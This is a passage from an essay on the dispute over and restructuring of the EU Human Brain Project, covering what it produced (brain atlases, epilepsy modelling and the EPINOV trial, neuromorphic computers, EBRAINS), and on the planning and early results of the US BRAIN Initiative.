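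Markram was angrier, telling Scientific American that neuroscience would need decades more to mature to the level of other disciplines, and that some of the critics relied on rumours and "just want money for their next experiment". He told Nature that the accusations about transparency were "entirely groundless" and that the criticisms were a minority view among participants. He was milder with Science|Business a few days later, admitting that the signatories included excellent scientists with some valid concerns. But he noted that only 5% of about 400 proposals to join the project had succeeded, and suggested that some people might have found rejection hard to accept.

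Financial self-interest explains only part of the protest. Eighteen groups had lost their place in the project's next phase, and the letter proposed moving the funds to grants that its signatories could compete for. But the signatories were also offering to give up a source of funding, and some had no connection with the project.

Meier told Nature that the computing side was content and that biologists were perhaps less used than physicists to projects of this size. He may have been right about his own section, but he was also defending himself as one of the project's three directors.

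Markram accepted some changes that the advisory boards had proposed shortly before the letter. Subproject leaders would elect the chair, who could not lead a subproject, and the executive committee, whose terms would last no more than three years. Zachary Mainen, a neuroscientist in Lisbon who helped organise the letter, replied that the changes did not go far enough because the project still needed to represent its members and the wider field instead of its executive board.

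The Commission answered on 18 July. Robert Madelin, the head of the directorate that ran the Flagships, wrote that the Human Brain Project's exact scope was "a matter for the project itself", as quoted in Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014). He promised that experts would report in September on governance and the balance between core and partnering projects, and he expected this to settle how cognitive neuroscience would fit in. Funders often leave scientific choices to scientists, and usually should, but the Commission had already made the largest choice by selecting Markram's plan and was now leaving the rest to the people whose decisions had caused the complaint.

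### The genome and CERN as precedents

Both sides argued over two famous examples of big science. Markram cited the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 and aimed to sequence all human DNA. He told Science|Business that scientists had feared it would take money from other experiments, but that molecular biologists had since become the best-funded scientists in the world.

That shows only that early opposition does not prove a big project will fail. Plenty of bad projects have met early opposition too. Frégnac and Laurent had the stronger argument on the more important question of whether the two tasks were alike. The genome project had a well-defined goal, and its obstacles were mostly technological. Its scientists could count the letters of DNA they had read and estimate how many remained. The HBP had no equivalent measure of progress, because nobody knew how much detail a simulation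 needs before it behaves like a brain.

Brains also vary far more than DNA does, even from moment to moment. Sceptics pointed out in The Daily Beast's *The Science Community’s Fight Over an Artificial Brain* that almost all of a person's cells carry the same DNA and that a sample is easy to take.

Frackowiak preferred to call the HBP "a CERN for the brain", after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Frégnac and Laurent rejected this comparison as well. CERN is a cooperative organisation built around large shared instruments. Physicists use these instruments to collect new data and test carefully constructed hypotheses, whereas a brain simulation mostly recombines existing data.

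The comparison with CERN works better for the databases and supercomputers the HBP was also building. Outside researchers can use them, which makes them a shared facility roughly like CERN, even if no single experiment depends on them. When the HBP's leaders redesigned its governance in 2015, they sought advice from directors of CERN, the European Space Agency and other large European research organisations, according to a presentation by the Human Brain Project (2015).

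### The mediation

In September 2014, the Commission's experts urged the HBP to bring neuroscience back, according to *Human Brain Project* (2014), a news item on the bioethics site Gènéthique. By then the project also had a mediator, Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich. Alexandre Pouget, a Geneva neuroscientist who had signed the letter, welcomed the appointment.

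Marquardt chaired a committee of 27 scientists that included people with ties to both sides. Dayan had signed the letter, and Marquardt's centre was running one of the HBP's supercomputers. According to Scientific American, all but two members backed a 53-page report that agreed with the critics almost point by point. The magazine does not name the two dissenters or give their reasons. The committee's near-unanimity carries more weight than the same verdict from the critics alone, because its members had such mixed interests.

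The committee praised the HBP as visionary and driven by science, but judged it too ambitious. It criticised the project for raising unrealistic expectations about understanding the brain and treating its diseases, which had damaged its scientific credibility. It wanted a new management structure and the return of cognitive and systems neuroscience, the study of how groups of brain cells and regions work together. It also asked for experiments on primates, as the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reported.

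The committee asked the directors to break the simulation into smaller, better-defined computing problems, each modelling a specific element of the brain, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015). In effect, the committee was tactfully dropping Markram's deadline. A team can finish and test a model of one circuit, which is hard to do with a model of a whole brain.

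According to Research Professional News, the report also warned that EU funding was shrinking, national agencies were reluctant to become partners, and the scientific goals were widening. The committee's own advice to restore cognitive neuroscience widened those goals further, which meant paying for more science from a smaller budget.

A separate review for the Commission, issued at the start of March 2015, reached some of the same conclusions. Grant's *Human Brain Project Reviewed* quotes the reviewers as asking for decisions that were "simple, fair, and transparent" and telling the HBP to avoid creating unrealistic expectations "at all costs". They gave the project until June to improve. Pouget felt vindicated, while the HBP called the review positive and stressed that it had met many of its first-year goals. Both readings are possible because the reviewers wanted to repair the project,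 not close it. The Commission again kept the reviewers' names secret.

The mediation report came out on 19 March 2015. Pipa and colleagues' ten-year assessment for the Commission and the HBP's presentation both wrongly date it to 2014, the year the mediation began.

### What changed in 2015

The board of directors did not wait for publication. On 26 February, with the mediators' report already in its hands, it voted to disband the three-person executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015). In March it accepted the mediators' recommendations. By the end of the year the critics had won more on management than on money:

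| What the critics wanted | Position at the end of 2015 |
|---|---|
| Less power for the three directors | A 22-member board had taken over from the executive committee |
| Cognitive neuroscience back in the core project | Restored, with four new projects chosen by open competition |
| A review by named experts | The mediators worked in the open, but the Commission's panel stayed anonymous |
| Money moved to individual grants if reform failed | The Commission kept funding the HBP |

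The open competition offered €8.9 million previously reserved for HBP members. That was a tenth of the next EU grant. The project also narrowed its cognitive neuroscience goals to memory, the sleep–wake cycle, visual processing and consciousness. Ebell said that every group, including Markram's, would have to reapply for funding every two years.

On 30 October 2015 the Commission signed the partnership agreement that the dispute had delayed. Scientific American's *Troubled Billion-Euro Brain Project Secures Another 3 Years' Funding*, a reprint of a Nature article, mistakenly gave the Commission's contribution as €89 million a year for three years, when €89 million was the total for the two-year grant.

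In September 2015 the Human Brain Project still expected a final EU grant of €100 million for 2023 to 2025, but the project closed before that grant was due to begin.

The partners' half of the funding was in trouble much earlier. In October 2015, few EU member states had committed any of the money that the HBP expected from them. The boycott threat cannot have helped, but national agencies had their own reasons to hesitate, including that they would be paying for projects somebody else selected. The available accounts do not show how much each factor contributed.

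The critics were only partly satisfied. In September, Mainen told Science|Business that things were moving in the right direction but might not go far enough (*Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project*, 2015). He did not yet know what the new board would change in practice, or whether the HBP would follow the scientific advice as well as the advice on management. In November, Frégnac said that he was still sceptical and that it was too early to judge the mediation's effect. Some neuroscientists from the first phase sat out the next one to see how the project developed.

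Markram kept his research group but lost his place in the executive leadership. Ebell said that by the autumn Markram had stopped attending internal meetings and was sending a representative. Disputes among the project's leaders continued under the new structure. Ebell resigned in August 2018, citing a change of university leadership and disagreements over governance and strategy, according to BioCentury's *Management tracks* (2018).

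The scientific direction changed more quietly. Even Dayan and Mainen supported the HBP's work on computational tools, shared data and mathematical models, and after 2015 the project put more of its effort into these. Katrin Amunts, a Jülich neuroanatomist who had stayed with the project, thought its tighter focus made success more likely. *The Human Brain Project: Creating a European Research Infrastructure to Decode the Human Brain*, by Amunts, Ebell and colleagues, appeared in 2016.

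## What the restructured Human Brain Project delivered

Amunts became the HBP's scientific director in 2016, the year the project launched its six computing platforms. She later told Nature that the platforms were "rather independent" at first. Connecting them took most of the project's remaining years. The management set up "co-design" projects, in which neuroscientists and engineers agreed in detail what a tool had to do before anyone built it. In the last phase, from April 2020, the HBP concentrated on three scientific areas and merged the platforms into EBRAINS, an online service that offers brain data, atlases, models and computing time.

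HBP researchers built detailed models of particular brain regions, mostly in rodents, but nobody in the project simulated a whole human brain cell by cell. For whole brains, the researchers used population models, which need much less computation. The first two highlights in Pipa and colleagues' assessment are an anatomical atlas and a program for simulating population models.

### An atlas built from many brains

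Anatomists divide the brain into areas by the size, density and layering of its cells, which an ordinary brain scan is too coarse to show. HBP researchers therefore cut post-mortem brains into sections 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies, made a digital image of each section and reassembled the images in three dimensions on a computer.

The borders between brain areas vary from person to person, so the researchers aligned several brains to a common template and calculated how often each point belonged to a given area. If a point lies inside the area in seven brains out of ten, its value on that area's map is 70%. The atlas contains more than 200 of these probabilistic maps. A scientist who sees something unusual in a patient's scan can look up which areas it probably lies in, then check what other researchers have found there about nerve fibres, chemical receptors or gene activity.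 The atlas also includes BigBrain, a model of one person's brain at close to single-cell resolution.

The HBP's researchers used the atlas to identify six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex. In another study, they compared scans of 73 people with depression and 73 healthy people. The maps divide the frontal pole, the foremost part of the brain, into two areas, and the inner one on the left side differed most between the groups. Researchers using ordinary anatomical labels would have treated the two areas as one and might have missed the difference.

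The project also made atlases of animal brains. Researchers have downloaded the rat atlas more than 30,000 times, according to the project's closing report, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*. That atlas has 224 regions, 112 of which are new.

The depression study shows that this kind of atlas can lead to new findings as well as store existing ones, although Frégnac and Laurent dismissed it in 2014 as a static catalogue.

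### A model of one patient's seizures

When drugs do not control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons can sometimes stop the seizures by removing the part of the brain where they start. About 40% of patients still have seizures after surgery, a figure that has hardly improved in 50 years, according to EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*. One reason is that the source is hard to find. Doctors put electrodes into the brain and wait for a seizure, but the electrodes cover only a few places, and a seizure can spread to several regions almost at once.

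The Virtual Epileptic Patient is a computer model that Viktor Jirsa's group at Aix-Marseille University developed to help with this search. It starts with two scans of the patient. One shows the anatomy, which the software divides into regions. The other tracks water moving along nerve fibres, which the software uses to estimate how strongly the regions connect. The software then assigns each region a set of equations that can produce seizure activity.

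At this stage the model includes the patient's wiring but has not yet been fitted to the patient's seizures. A program fits it using a statistical method called Bayesian inference. The program tries many settings for the brain regions and gives more weight to settings that reproduce the seizures recorded by the electrodes. The regions that have to start seizures for the model to match the recordings are its estimate of the source, and they can include regions that no electrode reached.

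This is a population model, far simpler than Markram's rat cortex, and Pipa and colleagues note that models of this kind cannot yet represent cognition. That may not matter for surgery, because the model is used for one narrow question and the patient's health after the operation at least partly shows whether the answer was right. The Blue Brain team rarely had a test this clear. Pipa and colleagues also call personalised modelling an "unforeseen" advance, so the HBP's most promising medical product was not part of its original plan.

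Jirsa's group first tested the method on patients who had already had surgery. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* reported that, among those who still had seizures afterwards, an average of about 41% of the regions the model identified were false positives by the study's measure. The researchers found this hopeful because many of these regions could be real seizure sources that the surgeons had left in place. The model could also have been wrong about them, and a study of past operations cannot show which, because nobody knows what would have happened if the surgeons had removed those regions.

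### The EPINOV trial

EPINOV, a randomised trial that began in June 2019, should provide a much better test. It planned to enrol 356 patients aged 12 to 65 whose epilepsy starts in one part of the brain and does not respond to drugs, according to the registry entry reproduced in trials.co's *Improving EPilepsy Surgery Management and progNOsis Using Virtual Epileptic Patient Software (VEP)* (2018). Nature and Physics World report that 11 French hospitals took part, but the Institut de Neurosciences des Systèmes' *Closing ceremony of RHU-EPINOV project* (2023) mentions 12 centres, and Pipa and colleagues mention 13.

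Every patient has the usual examinations, including the implanted electrodes. In the experimental arm, one of the trial's two arms, the surgical team also receives a report on the regions most likely to cause seizures according to the model. The doctors discuss the report with the other evidence and make the decision themselves, so the trial tests whether the model improves their judgement rather than testing the model alone. The main measure of success is freedom from seizures, without disabling side effects, 12 months later. According to the Institut de Neurosciences des Systèmes, the researchers will also examine how much the report influenced the doctors' decisions.

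The doctors know which patients are in which group, since they have to read the report to use it. This leaves some room for bias, because the main outcome includes a doctor's judgement of side effects. The trial may also be too small to detect a modest benefit. If the two groups are the same size and half of the patients without the model become seizure-free, the trial has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. It would probably miss a rise to 55%, which would still matter to patients.

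EPINOV is running late; its organisers had expected the main outcome data by December 2024. Jirsa told MedicalExpo e-Magazine that the team had finished enrolling and treating patients and was waiting for the one-year follow-up. On 9 December 2025 he presented what EBRAINS described as "first insights" at its annual meeting, but these did not include success rates. A colleague, Huifang Wang, described two patients. For one of them, the model indicated that surgeons could have removed less tissue and still stopped the seizures. This is encouraging but untested, because nobody performed the smaller operation.

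The team expected to finish evaluating patients in late 2026 and then analyse the data, and it does not appear to have published any outcome figures by early December 2026. Even if the results are good, VB-Tech, the spin-off company developing the commercial version, would have to test that version separately before hospitals could use it. A good result also would not vindicate the HBP's original plan, because the model works without simulating individual cells.

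### Two computers that imitate neurons

Supercomputers usually need several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large brain network, according to Pipa and colleagues. At three minutes per second, a single simulated day would take six months, which is far too long for studying how a brain learns or develops. The HBP supported two machines that avoid this problem in different ways.

SpiNNaker, which began as a British project, is digital. It divides the simulated neurons among a very large number of small processors. Each processor updates its neurons once per simulated millisecond, and when a neuron fires, its processor sends a short message to the processors that hold the receiving neurons. The machine runs at the same speed as a real brain, which makes it suitable for controlling robots. Because the neurons exist only in software, researchers can change how they behave.

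BrainScaleS, which began as an EU project, uses analogue circuits on chips as physical models of neurons. The circuits' voltages rise and fall in the same way as a neuron's, so the machine does not have to calculate them step by step. Each module is a silicon wafer with 448 of these chips. The circuits run about 10,000 times faster than the brain, so a simulated day takes about nine seconds. But researchers have less freedom to change the model neurons, because the chip's design fixes much of their behaviour.

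Both machines existed before the HBP. Pipa and colleagues consider the project's main contribution to be paying for the software that turned them into services open to outside researchers. The HBP also supported a second generation of chips for each machine. SpiNNaker was the first machine to run a widely used model of a small piece of cortex at the speed of a real brain. Other groups later matched it on different hardware built with much newer technology.

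Commercial success is less certain. The Dresden company SpiNNcloud Systems is selling the second version of SpiNNaker and has run pilot projects with BMW and the chipmaker Infineon. But during the HBP's ten years, the AI industry came to rely on graphics processors instead. Pipa and colleagues see brain-inspired chips as a promising way to reduce AI's energy use, which is a much weaker claim than showing that the chips have reduced it.

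### What the project's numbers can show

Pipa and four other outside experts finished assessing the HBP in July 2024. The project had produced over 3,000 publications, 92 patent filings and 12 new companies, and had exceeded 9 of its 15 performance targets. The experts credited it with a "transformative impact" on several fields. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* called the findings "strongly positive" and quoted Amunts saying she was glad that people outside the project now recognised its success.

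The Human Brain Project had counted 3,137 publications by September 2023. Of these, 2,252 were journal articles, and the rest included conference papers, book chapters, theses and preprints. About 88% of the publications came out after March 2016, and so after the restructuring. This does not prove that the restructuring made researchers more productive, because papers normally appear some years after the work is funded.

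The patent figure is less impressive than it looks because it counts applications. Elsewhere in the assessment, Pipa and colleagues mention 12 innovations with patent protection and 35 patents awaiting a decision. Among its performance targets, the HBP did best on the number of institutions that used EBRAINS or contributed data and models to it. Those targets are sensible for an online service, but a project could meet them without learning anything new about the brain.

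The numbers show that the HBP was productive and that other scientists used some of what it made, but not whether it was worth €607 million. That depends on what the same money would have produced as grants to individual researchers, which is how the signatories of the 2014 letter wanted it spent if reform failed. Some of the HBP's products would also have existed in some form without it, as the histories of SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS show.

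### Where the experts and the critics agree

Three neuroscientists gave Nature harsher verdicts as the project was ending. Frégnac, by then a member of the HBP, called its output "fragmented and mosaic-like". He saw clever applications but no integration across scales, and said the project had not touched the big problems. Fred Wolf, a theorist in Göttingen who had left the project after signing the open letter, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work but did not see one. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who was not part of the project, said that "basically, the 'goal' was to understand the brain" and that the project had never drawn up a list of reasonable questions to answer.

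These verdicts seem to contradict the assessment, but mostly they contradict its summary. In the detailed chapters, Pipa and colleagues make several of the same complaints:

- Early research on cognition produced "no major breakthroughs", mainly because the researchers made too little use of the project's shared resources.
- Even late in the project, some studies of cognition had no clear connection to its goals.
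- Work on brain-inspired AI was "quite fragmented" and had little direct effect on the applications that the HBP had promised.
- Few hospitals and researchers used the main platform for sharing medical data, while smaller platforms for particular kinds of data seemed to work better.

No sensible critic expected the HBP to explain the brain completely, so the experts' admission that scientists still do not fully understand it counts for little against the project. Hansel's objection is harder to answer. In 2015 the mediation committee asked for concrete objectives that the HBP could reach in the time available. Pipa and colleagues write that the project "responded in full" to the committee's recommendations. If it had, a neuroscientist looking back in 2023 should have been able to name the questions the project set out to answer.

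There is some evidence that narrower aims helped. Pipa and colleagues say the cognitive research was much more successful after the HBP reduced it to a few topics and tied them to particular tools. But they say the sudden change of research groups after the mediation had made this work less coherent for a time. The 2014 dispute therefore continued to harm the project after the critics had won back a place for cognitive neuroscience.

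Wolf's standard is demanding. Nobody can schedule a conceptual breakthrough, and neuroscientists with ordinary grants did not explain the brain in those ten years either. But the argument for giving one consortium so much money was that its members would achieve together what separate laboratories could not. The HBP did this only in some areas. Jirsa's group used BigBrain to make more detailed models of epileptic brains, and he told Nature that he could not have run EPINOV without EBRAINS. He also said that the robotics researchers still had "zero link" to the clinical researchers.

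Some of the most striking medical work needed little of this integration. A Dutch team built an implant that sends visual patterns directly to the brain and tested it in monkeys, then in a small number of blind people. A team in Lausanne used models of patients' spinal cords to design and place implants that helped paralysed people stand and walk. Both results are valuable, but ordinary grants could have funded them.

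The HBP's defenders saw its purpose differently. John Ngai, who directed the NIH's part of the BRAIN Initiative, told Nature that big science need not aim at a moonshot when the steps towards the goal are uncertain, and he called EBRAINS a valuable tool. O'Leary thought the communities of scientists the project brought together would be its lasting legacy. By this standard, the restructured HBP did fairly well. However, a shared tool is worth its cost only if people keep using it and somebody keeps funding it.

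### EBRAINS after the project

EBRAINS officially opened in 2019 and joined the European list of priority research facilities in 2021. At the end of the HBP, it offered over 1,000 datasets and about 250 models, and the project counted 8,475 returning users from 1,491 institutions. That count includes people who visit rarely as well as those who depend on the service, so monthly figures are more informative. In 2024, about 1,500 people a month used the human brain atlas, which is respectable for a specialised scientific tool but small compared with the number of neuroscientists worldwide.

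The service has also given brain researchers access to supercomputers. When the HBP began, only a handful of neuroscience projects had time on them. The network of computing centres behind EBRAINS has since given time to more than 100 projects.

EBRAINS nearly lost its main source of funding before the HBP ended. In March 2023 the Commission rejected its application for €38 million. After talks with the HBP, the Commission reopened the call in June, and the second application succeeded. The new project, EBRAINS 2.0, began in January 2024 and runs until 2026. It receives a little under €13 million a year. The HBP's last EU grant came to about €43 million a year, but that also paid for a great deal of research.

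The EU has set aside about €32 million for the next round, and the call's only topic is running and improving EBRAINS. Applications closed on 16 June 2026, and the European Research Executive Agency's *RIs services to support health research, accelerate the green transition* lists October 2026 as the date for notifying applicants. The agency does not seem to have publicly named a winner by early December. The new project would start in June 2027, so EBRAINS may need other funding for about five months if the current grant stops at the end of 2026.

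The conditions of the call suggest that the Commission wants more than a research archive. According to CORDIS's *Implementing digital services to empower neuroscience research for health*, applicants must show how they will provide companies and hospitals with services that go beyond "limited pilot phases or academic prototypes". They must also add AI tools and develop foundation models for neuroscience, large AI models that researchers can adapt to many tasks. EBRAINS has separately asked scientists to propose priorities for a plan covering 2026 to 2036, but it offers no direct funding for the proposals it selects.

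## How the BRAIN Initiative became a programme for tools

The American programme began with a goal as extravagant as Markram's. In September 2011, 25 scientists met at Chicheley Hall in England to discuss how neuroscience and nanoscience could help each other. In the last session, Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, proposed developing technology to record "every spike from every neuron" in a neural circuit. Several participants objected that this was impossible, that it would cost too much, or that it would produce more data than researchers could handle. George Church, a pioneer of the Human Genome Project, replied that critics had said the same about that project. That evening, as Yuste (2017) recalls in *The Origins of the BRAIN Initiative*, he, Church and three others circulated a draft of what they called the Brain Activity Map.

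### Every spike from every neuron

Yuste had trained in a tradition that treated the single neuron as the unit of brain function, but the proposal rested on his later view that the important unit was a group of neurons firing together. He drew on a 1982 model by the physicist John Hopfield, in which neurons that feed signals back to one another settle into stable patterns of activity. Each pattern can store a memory, although no single cell contains it. A researcher who records one cell at a time in such a network sees only occasional firing and misses the pattern. Borrowing a comparison from Francis Crick, Yuste likened this to watching a television screen one pixel at a time.

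In a white paper, *The Whole Brain Activity Map*, the five scientists said their ultimate goal was a functional map of the human brain, which would show the activity passing through the connections that an ordinary connectome describes. *Neural Circuit Mapping Project* (Yuste, Alivisatos and colleagues, 2012) stated the ultimate goal more starkly, as recording all the activity of every neuron in the brain at once.

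Existing methods fell far short of this. In calcium imaging, researchers use a microscope to film neurons containing a dye or protein that glows when the calcium level changes, as it does when a neuron fires. According to the white paper, this worked for up to 1,000 cells in tissue no more than half a millimetre thick. The proposers also wanted sensors that respond directly to voltage, and silicon probes with thousands of electrodes instead of dozens. For human brains, Yuste suggested synthetic cells that would record nearby spikes as errors in their DNA. He admitted this was speculative, according to Alzforum's *Proposed Brain Activity Map Seeks to Crack Neuronal Code*.

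Tom Kalil of the White House science office supported the idea enthusiastically. Yuste recalls that at a meeting in August 2012, just after NASA had landed a rover on Mars, Kalil asked the scientists whether people might remember them as "the generation that solved the brain". The proposers held workshops with more than 100 experts and made their scientific case in the journal Neuron.

By March 2013, Alivisatos and colleagues were promising less. In *The Brain Activity Map* (2013), they called the project "essentially a technology-building research program". They expected researchers to monitor or control tens of thousands of neurons within five years, at least ten times as many by year ten, and a million by year 15. A million neurons would cover the whole brain of a zebrafish or several areas of a mouse's cortex, but only about one in 86,000 of the neurons in a human brain. The proposal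 had therefore started to turn into a programme for tools before NIH's planners began work. But the public heard about something grander; Nextgov's *Why Some Scientists Aren't Happy About Obama's $3 Billion Brain Research Plan* (2013) described a definitive map of how the human brain's roughly 100 billion neurons interact.

### Mitra's objections

Partha Mitra, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued in Scientific American's *What's Wrong with the Brain Activity Map Proposal* that the goal itself made no sense. A neuron fires partly because of its neighbours and partly because of what is happening to the animal, so to interpret every spike, researchers would also have to record every stimulus and everything the animal did. They would then have to repeat this in other animals, since each has a different history, and they would never finish. They could instead record fewer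 neurons under controlled conditions, but neuroscientists were already doing that. Mitra thought this narrower goal would make the project specialised technology development rather than a moonshot.

Even a complete recording would show only what one brain happened to do. Mitra compared it to taping every English sentence a person speaks. The recorder could play the sentences back, but nobody would say it knew English. Scientists want to know the laws that determine what a brain can do. Mitra argued that these laws depend on the wiring and the properties of single cells, which the proposal neglected.

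Mitra also thought the proposers had misunderstood the physics they cited. Physicists discovered the laws of heat by studying whole objects, long before they understood the motion of molecules, and most microscopic details turned out not to matter. He expected the same to be true of the brain's collective behaviour, so he saw no reason to measure every spike to find it.

Mitra was right about the slogan, but his argument is weaker against the plan behind it. The proposers wanted to control neurons as well as record them. If researchers can produce a pattern of activity and see what the animal does, they can test what the pattern causes, which they could not learn from Mitra's tape. He also argued that partial recordings would certainly not solve all the problems if complete ones would not. That is true, but a recording of 10,000 neurons might still solve some of them.

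Mitra's most troubling point for a tools programme was that many laboratories had spent two decades recording from dozens to hundreds of neurons at once without, in his view, gaining any tremendous new insight. Much of the activity could be explained by correlations between pairs of cells. If so, recording ten times as many cells would not necessarily bring much more understanding. Mitra had a stake in the argument, because he was working on a wiring map of the mouse brain and thought such maps should come first. He also criticised the European plan, for trying to simulate a brain without the necessary data.

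In Live Science's *Obama's Brain Map Initiative Needs a Rethinking*, Peter Dayan doubted that the American project had an endpoint. With the genome, he said, "you just have to read out a few billion base pairs and you're done". He signed the open letter against the HBP a year later.

### The fear of losing grants

Many scientists worried more about money. Press reports in February 2013, when automatic budget cuts threatened NIH, suggested that the government would spend $300 million a year for ten years. BrainFacts' *A Manhattan Project to Map the Brain* estimated that $300 million would pay for more than 700 conventional research grants a year. One neuroscientist told Science that the field was "already so strapped we're at the breaking point", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Why are 600 brain scientists protesting a huge brain research study?* (2014). The article also mentioned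 the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas that Congress cancelled in 1993. Physicists in other fields had wondered how much money it would leave for them.

The proposers, Alivisatos and colleagues, shared this concern and wrote that the money must not come from existing neuroscience programmes. The first year's budget was also much smaller than rumoured, with $40 million from NIH. But it is hard to check whether money is new, because nobody knows what Congress would otherwise have given to the rest of the field.

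### Fourteen months of consultation

When NIH set up its working group in April 2013, none of the five original proposers was on it. Yuste was sad to be left behind but thought it was best for the project, since nobody could accuse the proposers of a conflict of interest. But three of the group's 15 experts, Karl Deisseroth, John Donoghue and Terrence Sejnowski, had signed the March article with Yuste, and a fourth, David Tank, had supervised Yuste's postdoctoral research. The group also included Eve Marder, who later warned that a detailed brain simulation could end up complicated and wrong. NIH's *BRAIN 2025* also lists four government officials as ex officio members.

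The group held four workshops in the summer of 2013, on molecular methods, large-scale recording and anatomy, theory and data analysis, and research on humans. Members of the public could comment at each workshop or through a website. In September the group published an interim report on what to fund first. NIH turned the report's priorities into calls for applications, which led to $46 million of awards in fiscal year 2014, according to the group's own account (Jorgenson, Newsome and colleagues, 2015).

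The group then held an open meeting at the Society for Neuroscience's conference in November and consulted the presidents of clinical societies, private institutes and other government agencies. It delivered BRAIN 2025 on 5 June 2014, a month before the open letter against the HBP. Consultation gave critics a chance to change the plan before most of the money was committed, although it did not guarantee a good one. By contrast, many participants in the HBP had expected to settle the details after the project won its funding.

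### What BRAIN 2025 promised

The group set seven priorities:

1. Identify the brain's cell types and find ways to target each one.
2. Map the brain's wiring at every scale, from synapses to the whole brain.
3. Record the activity of large numbers of neurons.
4. Change that activity to find out what it causes.
5. Develop theories and statistical methods to make sense of the data.
6. Develop technology for studying and treating the human brain, partly by working with patients who already have electrodes implanted.
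7. Combine all of these to explain how neural activity produces thought, emotion, perception and action.

The first five items on the list match the five things Newsome's engineer would want. The list also addressed some of Mitra's criticism by including wiring and cell types as separate items alongside recording. Yuste noted that the group took no position on his belief that brain function emerges from groups of neurons.

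The programme should be judged by its seventh priority. Bargmann, Newsome and their colleagues wrote that the programme's most important outcome would be "a comprehensive, mechanistic understanding of mental function", which is at least as ambitious as simulating a brain. The tools were a means to that end, and excellent microscopes alone would not have achieved the programme's main aim.

The timetable emphasised technology in fiscal years 2016 to 2020 and discovery from 2021 to 2025. The two phases overlapped because researchers need to try a tool on real scientific problems to find out whether it works.

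Many of the milestones were specific. Within five years, the group wanted a complete census of cell types in two regions, perhaps the retina and spinal cord, and a preliminary one in at least four more. It wanted silicon probes with hundreds to thousands of contacts, and microscopes that could record 10,000 to 100,000 neurons in a behaving mammal. Fast methods at the time usually recorded tens to hundreds. The longer-term goals included a "brain button", a self-contained implant that would record and stimulate many neurons in a person without wires through the skull. The group called the milestones very ambitious and did not expect researchers to meet them all on time.

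The $4.5 billion estimate was much rougher, because the group did no detailed cost analysis and based its figures on the price of similar research. The total also includes $400 million of NIH spending in the first year, so the gradual build-up that the group recommended would have cost less. But the group called its estimates "extremely optimistic", and the budget left out the cost of getting new implants approved for human use, which could be $100 million to $200 million for each one.

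Even at full size, the programme would have made up only about 5% of NIH's spending on brain research, which limited the damage it could do to other work.

### Open calls and small teams

The working group thought it "senseless to choose a single funding mechanism or set of investigators" at such an early stage, so it did not choose the laboratories that would carry out its plan. NIH published calls for applications on particular problems. Researchers proposed their own solutions, panels of outside scientists reviewed the proposals, and NIH chose which to fund. Jorgenson, Newsome and colleagues expected discoveries to be made by small groups in hundreds of laboratories, "not by a central planning committee".

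BRAIN 2025 suggested grants of several sizes. One or two lead scientists could try a risky new technology. Teams of two to five could develop a tool further, with its makers working alongside the neuroscientists who would use it. Teams of that size could also combine experiments and theory to study a question such as how memory works. Larger groups across several sites would study humans and other primates. The planners expected some ideas to fail, and thought NIH would be too cautious if most projects succeeded predictably.

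This approach helps when nobody knows which method will work. If one laboratory's voltage sensor fails, another laboratory can continue with a different design, and NIH can change its next call for proposals. By contrast, in the HBP's original structure, three directors could change the plan for everyone.

Small teams are less suited to work that requires many laboratories to measure the same thing in the same way. BRAIN 2025 warned that a census of cell types would be harder to coordinate than the Human Genome Project, whose laboratories had all used one standard technology. In 2017 NIH launched a network for this census and planned to spend $250 million on it over five years. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative* (2018) calls it the programme's largest project up to that time. Its members had to work as a team and agree on standards, methods and a common framework for their data, but their task was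 much narrower than the HBP's.

### The price of flexibility

When the planners dropped the slogan about every spike, they also gave up a goal that anyone could understand and, at least in principle, measure progress towards. The individual milestones, such as the number of neurons recorded, were clear, but meeting all of them would not show that scientists understood mental function. Dayan's complaint about the missing finishing line therefore applies at least as strongly to BRAIN 2025 as to the proposal he criticised.

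The group proposed different measures for different stages. In the short run, NIH could check whether researchers had access to the new tools, and later whether scientists outside the programme were using the data. In the long run, it would look for scientific and medical advances. The group also wanted a scientific advisory board to revise the plan as the field changed. These are sensible ways to manage research, but they make it hard to say when the programme has failed, because the hardest test, whether it has led to scientific and medical advances, always comes last.

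No single team was responsible for combining the work on cell types, wiring, recordings and theory, either. The seventh priority depended on researchers choosing to bring these together in the same experiments. NIH could encourage this with grants, but it could not require a laboratory to come up with an idea that connected them.

### The 2019 review

Halfway through the programme, NIH asked a second working group, led by Catherine Dulac of Harvard and John Maunsell of the University of Chicago, to review the plan. Its 2019 report, *The BRAIN Initiative 2.0*, kept the seven priorities but recommended adding larger, coordinated projects, including an atlas of human brain cells, a wiring map of the mouse brain and a set of tools for targeting particular cell types.

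The review also put more emphasis on treatment, as its subtitle, *From Cells to Circuits, Toward Cures*, suggests. The 2014 group had wanted the programme to look for general mechanisms and left research on specific diseases to other parts of NIH. The atlas, the wiring map and the cell-targeting tools were resources for other scientists, even though the original timetable had set aside the years after 2020 mainly for discovery.

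## What the BRAIN Initiative's money produced, and its budget fall

Researchers far exceeded some of BRAIN 2025's technical milestones. In *High-speed, cortex-wide volumetric recording of neuroactivity* (2021), Demas, Manley and colleagues used BRAIN grants and other funding to record the activity of about a million neurons across a mouse's cortex. That was ten times the plan's upper target for the first five years, and Yuste and his co-proposers had not expected recordings of that size until year 15.

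However, the microscope took only about two images a second, so it showed roughly how active each cell had been but missed the timing of single spikes. The team took five images a second when it filmed a smaller volume of about 200,000 neurons. Recording "every spike from every neuron" is still far off, even in a mouse.

Researchers also made progress on wiring maps, including those of a fruit fly's brain and a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. But the programme's largest early project was the census of cell types.

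### Sorting cells by their genes

Almost every cell in a body carries the same genes, but each cell uses only some of them. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA, and the mixture of RNA in a neuron differs from one type of neuron to another. The census sorts cells by this mixture:

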